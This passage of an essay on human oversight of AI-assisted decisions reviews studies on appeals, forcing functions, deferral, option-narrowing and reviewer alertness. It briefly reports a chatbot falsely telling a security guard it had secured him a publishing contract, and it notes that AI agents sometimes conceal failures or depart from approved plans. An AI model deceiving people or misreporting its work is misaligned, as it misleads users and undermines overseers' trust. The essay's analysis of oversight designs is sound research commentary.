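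The results seem to conflict with Albright's explanation that bail judges follow recommendations because they expect some of the blame to fall on the algorithm. But the comparisons are different, since a judge may be blamed less with a recommendation than with none, while a caseworker may be blamed more with an AI partner than with a human one. Judges could also be wrong about how others would see them.

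### The person on the other side of the decision

The arguments so far mostly concern the reviewer. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on oversight has focused on the operator when it should have focused on the affected person. A judge or caseworker may exercise sound judgement and still leave that person no way to understand, question or reshape the decision.

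"Opting" comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that change someone's life and are hard to reverse. A person who opts confronts such a choice as her own, while one who drifts enters a new life through inertia or procedure. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. Suppose software tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for housing support and suggests a room in another town. She accepts and doesn't appeal. The office may record that she chose to move, even though she never knew she could question the refusal.

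Ji opens with a more extreme case from China. A chatbot praised the poems of a security guard in Guangdong, then claimed it had negotiated a publishing contract for him with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. No institution had made a decision about him, so a human reviewer would have had nothing to check. He lacked a reliable way to find out whether what the chatbot described would happen.

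Ji also finds the usual idea of recourse too narrow. Computer scientists have developed *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone what would have had to be different for her to get another result. The claimant with the fraud score of 82 might learn that she would have scored 60 if she had moved only once. That would be accurate but useless, because she has already moved three times. Later research on *actionable recourse* focuses on changes within a person's control, such as supplying a missing tenancy agreement. Both methods take the system's goal and categories as given, so neither addresses the claimant's real objection, which is that moving to escape a violent partner should never have counted as a sign of fraud.

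The paper offers philosophical argument and no data, and it slightly overstates the case against concentrating on the operator. A claimant who needs her rent paid already knows what she wants, so ordinary recourse would give her most of what she lacks. But she also needs an operator to hear her, because explaining her reason for moving won't help unless someone has the authority to act on it.

### Few people appeal, and many of them win

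American health insurance has unusually good figures on what recourse achieves. KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected them in two 2025 reports, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. The first covers requests for advance approval of care under privately run Medicare plans, which mainly serve older people. The second covers bills from in-network doctors and hospitals under plans that people buy for themselves on the federal marketplace.

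| | Medicare plans: requests for care | Marketplace plans: bills |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 2023 | 3.2 million | 73 million |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.7% | under 1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 81.7% | 44% |
| Share of all refusals reversed on appeal | 9.6% | under 0.5% |

The figures include refusals by people as well as those that software recommended, so they can't show how often AI is wrong. They also don't show that insurers were wrong in 81.7 per cent of all Medicare refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. But insurers reversed about 306,000 Medicare refusals, or nearly one in ten. The number that would have been reversed on appeal must be higher, unless everyone with a good case appealed.

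For the few who use it, an appeal can be a much stronger safeguard than the first review because it brings in new evidence and someone with a particular reason to doubt the result. It works less well if the new reviewer applies the same faulty standard, as Cigna's second doctor did with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

Most people never get that far. They may not know they can appeal, be too ill to try, or decide a small bill isn't worth the effort. Others may accept the refusal because they think it is right. An insurer's records look the same in all these cases, so drift can be mistaken for choice, as Ji points out. People with the least time and help are likely to miss out most, so an equal right may mainly benefit those already best able to defend themselves.

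Low appeal rates also weaken the insurer's reason to get the first decision right. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal refusals from its bulk review process. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 tests that cost $350 each, 5 per cent of the patients appeal and half of those win. The insurer pays for 25 tests, or $8,750, and avoids paying the other $341,250. Even if every appeal succeeded, it would avoid paying $332,500.

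A successful appeal can help people who did not appeal if the institution checks similar cases for the same error. If a benefits office restores one payment because its software misinterpreted moves out of a women's shelter, it can search for other claimants whose payments stopped for the same reason and restore theirs without waiting for them to ask. The office would need a record of why each appeal succeeded and someone with the authority to reopen decisions that nobody had challenged.

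## Which designs keep a person's judgement independent?

An appeal comes only after a decision has done harm, so a claimant is better off if the first reviewer judges her claim well. Urging reviewers to be careful may achieve little. Managers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed biased software as closely as fair software, even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. Designers can instead change what reviewers see first, how much work each answer takes, which cases reach them and which answers they can give. Most of these changes take extra time, and some improve decisions but give the reviewer less control over them.

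### Judging before looking

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Recording an answer first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts mental shortcuts such as "the software is usually right". Doctors use others, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online.

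Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so its suggestion was wrong. In two ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion. The table covers their choice of ingredient to remove.

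| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient more than three times as often with the forcing designs, but still much less often than people who never saw a suggestion. Accuracy over all the questions did not improve. The averages imply that the gain was offset by slightly lower accuracy when the AI was right (roughly 67 per cent instead of 72).

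Later experiments fit this pattern. Making their own judgement first helped the trainee teachers in Yan's study, who got bad advice half the time. In Kokje's study, participants who had to ask for the AI's answer did worse than others when that answer was right, as it usually was.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer is what helps. A delay might help as much. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that a recorded answer also leaves an audit trail. A benefits office that kept its caseworkers' first answers could work out how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

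Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, but the evidence is mixed. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) but didn't find them more demanding, and the small differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. However, participants who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could therefore easily pick the less protective one.

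The benefit may also be larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

A more obvious drawback is time, since a 30-second wait on each of 400 claims would take up 200 minutes of a caseworker's day. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people still think first after a month or just type something quickly to reach the suggestion.

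### The price of disagreeing

Many offices ask for a written reason when a person overrides the software's recommendation. If they don't also ask for one when the person accepts it, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, and this affects which errors the person corrects.

Suppose the caseworker can pay or stop a claim, and both mistakes are equally bad. She thinks the recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong. She would spend up to *L* minutes to avoid a mistake, and writing a reason takes *t* minutes. Accepting has an expected cost of *pL*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* + *t*. Overriding is therefore worth her while only if

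*p* > 1/2 + *t*/(2*L*)

If a reviewer would spend 30 minutes to avoid a mistake, and has to spend 12 minutes writing a reason each time she overrides the software, she will override only when she is more than 70 per cent sure that it is wrong. She will therefore accept some recommendations that she thinks are probably mistaken. If a reason takes 30 minutes to write, she will never override, even though nobody has told her to agree. If people also let doubtful outputs stand when they expect to have no good explanation, as Sterz and colleagues suggest, that would also discourage her from overriding.

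The records also become lopsided. A manager can question every override because each has a reason attached, but has no reasoning to examine when the caseworker agreed with the machine.

The office has a reasonable defence, since it needs to catch people like the racist admissions officer. If most overrides are poor, as they were among most of the bail judges in Angelova's study, discouraging them could also reduce mistakes. But the extra writing most discourages the overrides that take longest to explain, and how long they take to explain has little to do with whether they are right. An experienced caseworker may notice something odd about a file well before she can say what it is.

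If agreeing with the software took as much effort as overriding it, *t* would drop out of the condition and she would override whenever she thought the software was probably wrong. Two-minute notes on all 400 claims would take over 13 hours, so the office can't require them. It could instead require notes on 20 claims picked at random each day, whatever she decided, which would take 40 minutes. Or it could require written reasons for every decision to stop a payment, whether she or the software proposed it. That would push caseworkers towards paying, but the office would be openly choosing to risk wrongly paying some claims over wrongly stopping others, and every claimant who lost her payment would have a written reason she could challenge.

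Outsiders may struggle to find out how an institution has arranged this. When someone used freedom of information law to ask about the business rules of a British Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, the department released some of the information with parts blacked out. In *Home Office* (2024), Britain's information regulator, the ICO, decided that the department could withhold those parts under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls. Some secrecy about how officials select cases is understandable, because people could use the details to avoid enforcement. That argument is much weaker for the form an official fills in, and any department could publish whether rejecting a recommendation takes more writing than accepting it.

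### One plan instead of fifty prompts

Mitchell and colleagues treat a reviewer's attention as scarce and suggest asking for it less often and on larger questions. A user could approve an AI agent's plan before the agent starts work. Or, in *batch review*, the agent could finish a meaningful piece of work and then show all the changes together. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single prompts, so they evidently have more to say about plans.

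But an agent may depart from a plan its user has approved. Suppose an agent plans to move a company's customer records in 40 steps, and each step independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of going as described. The chance that all 40 go as described is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one in five users who approved this sound plan would get something they hadn't approved. Because agents sometimes conceal failures, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions.

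Batch review at least covers what the agent did. It can also make individual changes easier to judge, because a strange line of code may make sense beside the line that uses it. But it comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of the records. For such actions, Mitchell and colleagues propose a separate check, in which the agent must get explicit verification before acting and may have to offer several options instead of one.

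Grouping decisions supports a reviewer's judgement when they belong to one piece of work and the reviewer can reject one without losing the rest. Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, but each claim concerned a different patient, so the doctors learned nothing about any claim by seeing them together. Batching only made signing faster.

### When the machine chooses the cases

An institution can also save attention by sending a person only some of the cases. In *learning to defer*, developers train software to either answer a case or pass it to a person. The training data include what people decided in past cases as well as the right answers, so the software can estimate where a person is likely to do better. For a case *x*, it defers if

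P(person is right | *x*) − P(machine is right | *x*) > *k*

where *k* is the price the institution puts on the person's time. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, mention a related method called algorithmic triage, in which a person acts in some situations and an AI agent acts in the rest.

Dividing claims between software and a caseworker can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose benefits software is right on 97 per cent of 900 ordinary claims but only 70 per cent of 100 unusual ones, while a caseworker is right on 90 per cent of both. The software alone would make 57 mistakes and the caseworker alone would make 100. If the software settles the ordinary claims and she decides the unusual ones, they would make 37. She doesn't have to work out when to trust the software. And if the office hides the software's recommendation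 on the claims she receives, that recommendation can't sway her.

She then judges 100 claims independently and has no say in the other 900. The software can refer a claim to her only if something in its data marks the claim as doubtful. A woman who moved four times to escape a violent partner may look like an ordinary fraud case to the software, so her file may never reach anyone who could ask why she moved. Low-scoring patients in Obermeyer's study were in the same position, because the hospital never asked doctors about them.

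Managers can also shrink the caseworker's role without changing her powers. She is 20 percentage points more accurate than the software on the unusual claims, so if managers set *k* above 0.2, she will receive none of them. They might do this to save money in a difficult year, and under her job description she would still decide all claims referred to her.

The office could limit the damage by letting caseworkers and claimants pull any claim out of the automatic queue. It could also send caseworkers a random sample of the claims the software would have settled. A 5 per cent sample of the 900 would add 45 files and contain, on average, one or two of the software's 27 mistakes. This would correct few errors, but over time the office would learn how often the software is wrong when it reports high confidence. A random sample doesn't rely on the software to identify where it might have failed,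 which is why election auditors also sample paper ballots.

### A shorter menu

Straitouri and colleagues' system leaves every decision to a person but limits the options. They tested it on 1,600 people playing a forest-fire game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and fire spreads from burning tiles to their neighbours. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile but can't select any that the system has faded.

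An AI that has learned the game gives every burning tile a score, *q*, which the system rescales to run from 0 to 1. It then offers the top-scoring tile and every other tile *a* for which

*q*(*a*) + *W* ≥ *q*(best) − *ε*

Here *W* is a small random boost, and *ε* determines how far below the best score a tile can be and still be offered to the player. If *ε* is 1, the player can choose any burning tile. If it is close to 0, the player can usually choose only the AI's top tile. The random boost makes average results change smoothly as *ε* changes, so the researchers could design an algorithm that finds the best setting efficiently. The algorithm tries the middle of each range of values, drops the ranges that do badly and splits the others in half.

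Players did best with *ε* at about 0.1. Their average result was 29.65 per cent better than that of people who could choose any tile, and 2.31 per cent better than the AI's. The best setting should do at least as well as either on average, because the settings run from a free choice to the AI's choice, but it did better than both. The margin over the AI is small, and the researchers seem to have picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure it, which would tend to exaggerate the gain. They also describe the task as a toy game and say the method needs testing on real decisions.

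These players may not have gained agency. Straitouri and colleagues treat *ε* as controlling the "level of human agency", with full agency at 1 and none near 0. By that definition, the players did better because they had less agency.

That definition covers how many options people have, but not what they can do with them. A player who faces 15 burning tiles and can't tell which ones matter has a free choice but little influence over the fire. With three good tiles to choose from, she may see that one threatens a dense patch of trees and choose it for that reason. The result is also some evidence that players used judgement. If the AI always takes its top tile when it plays alone, people could beat it only by sometimes choosing a better one.

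On the other hand, a player can differ from the AI only where the AI's scores are close. This limit matters little in a game where everyone wants to save trees, but it matters more in the situations that Straitouri and colleagues give as reasons for combining people and machines, such as when a doctor has learned something by talking to a patient. If the software ranks treatments without information from that conversation, it may remove the treatment that the conversation supports, leaving the doctor unable to choose it.

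Getting a better result from fewer choices improves performance, but it increases agency only if the person has some control over how the choices are narrowed. A doctor who asks for the three best-supported treatments, and can bring back the full list, is using the software to focus her own judgement. Letting people bring back the full list would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because part of the system's benefit comes from blocking bad choices they would otherwise make. The size of this loss can't be estimated from the experiment, because players couldn't restore the faded tiles. The experiment also recorded only the state of the game, the players' moves and their rewards, not how much control players felt they had.

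### Comments in place of a recommendation

Software can also help people reason without proposing an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. On a simulated trading platform, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, used 31 funds to manage a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. Each person made one set of trades with each of two assistants, in random order.

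One assistant recommended particular funds when the user clicked a button. The other required the user to write a plan with reasons first, then returned the plan with comments in bold. The researchers had instructed this second assistant not to recommend specific funds, but it might point out, for example, that a technology fund held shares in only a few large companies.

| | Recommendations | Comments on the person's plan |
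|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied afterwards | 43% | 67% |
| Participants who preferred it | 11 | 10 |

People who got comments took twice as long, mostly because they had to write the plan. Their confidence matched their later satisfaction more closely, which may mean they understood the risks better. Their portfolios also spread across slightly more countries, although recommendations improved balance across industries slightly more. With only 21 participants and no significance tests, these differences may be due to chance.

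Reicherts and colleagues asked participants to rate how much control they felt on a slider from −50 (the AI made the decision entirely) to +50 (the participant did). They report no results from it, so their evidence about control comes from interviews. Several people said that comments left them more freedom to think. One admitted following the recommendations "without thinking too much about it", while another reflected more with recommendations than with comments. Even with results, the slider would show only how much control people felt, which can differ from how much they had.

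The researchers also estimated the AI's influence on the trades. With comments, 23 per cent of the trades differed from the person's written plan, and with recommendations, 45 per cent matched something the AI had proposed. The second figure is probably too high, because people may have wanted some of those funds anyway, so recommendations did not necessarily have twice the effect of comments.

Comments can also weaken judgement. Some participants found them mainly reassuring, and one noticed that they had been looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. The comments were most useful to people who were still making up their minds, while some who had already worked out a full plan dismissed them as noise. Rules that require people to judge first carry the same risk that they will dismiss what they see afterwards.

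In the benefits office, a tool of this kind might read the caseworker's draft decision and comment that the draft doesn't mention why the claimant moved. That could prompt her to make a phone call, which a score of 82 would not. Which gaps the tool pointed out would still influence her, but she could check each comment against the file.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

All these designs depend on the reviewer being alert and knowing the work. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep her alert and knowledgeable, and observe that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits can work even when her judgement is failing. A form on which she records her own judgement first, however, depends on her making an effort each time.

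*Planted errors* can train reviewers as well as test them, because the office knows the right answer to each planted claim and can immediately tell the caseworker whether she got it right. If the office plants one in every 100 claims and she handles 400 a day, she gets this feedback four times a day. The office has to make sure that approving a planted recommendation never affects a real person, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. She may also learn to spot only the kinds of error that the office thinks to plant.

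*Outcome feedback* on real cases would avoid that problem when the truth eventually becomes known. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers re-examine past decisions, though they don't list outcome feedback separately. Berger and colleagues found that synergy tended to be higher in experiments with feedback, which gives some reason to expect it to help.

*Practice without the machine* leads to extra mistakes, but an office can estimate how many. If a caseworker is wrong on 10 per cent of claims working alone and on 3 per cent with the software, handling 50 of every 1,000 claims unaided will add three or four mistakes. It also keeps her in practice on ordinary files and gives the office 50 independent judgements to compare with the software's. If the two sets of judgements start to differ more often than usual, the software may have developed a fault.

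*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before they tire or stop paying attention. The drawback is that a newcomer doesn't know the history of the work. Rotation therefore suits separate benefits claims better than a long session with an AI agent, where a new supervisor would have to work out what the agent had done over the previous hours.

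Mitchell and colleagues wrote their list for people who supervise AI agents. They report no experiments of their own, and much of the support for it comes from other settings.

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Judging first | Experiments in which people received one recommendation at a time |
| Approving plans | Usage figures from a coding agent |
| Planted errors | Anthropic's test with a coding agent, which measured catch rates but didn't try to raise them |
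| Outcome feedback | Comparisons between experiments, mostly on single recommendations |
| Practice without the machine | Concern about deskilling, on which the colonoscopy studies conflict |
| Rotation | Older research on how people monitor automated systems, including a 1996 study |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | None yet: Mitchell and colleagues propose it themselves |

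Supervising an agent means following a long sequence of connected actions, so a method that works for single recommendations may not work here. A user can't easily record her own answer before each of 200 commands, but she could write down what she expects the agent to change and compare that with what it did.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adapt to whatever their managers measure. If managers reward long review times, staff can leave files open while they do something else. If managers punish missed errors, a caseworker can protect herself by rejecting anything that looks slightly odd, which harms honest claimants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining, which would give her much less reason to game the test.
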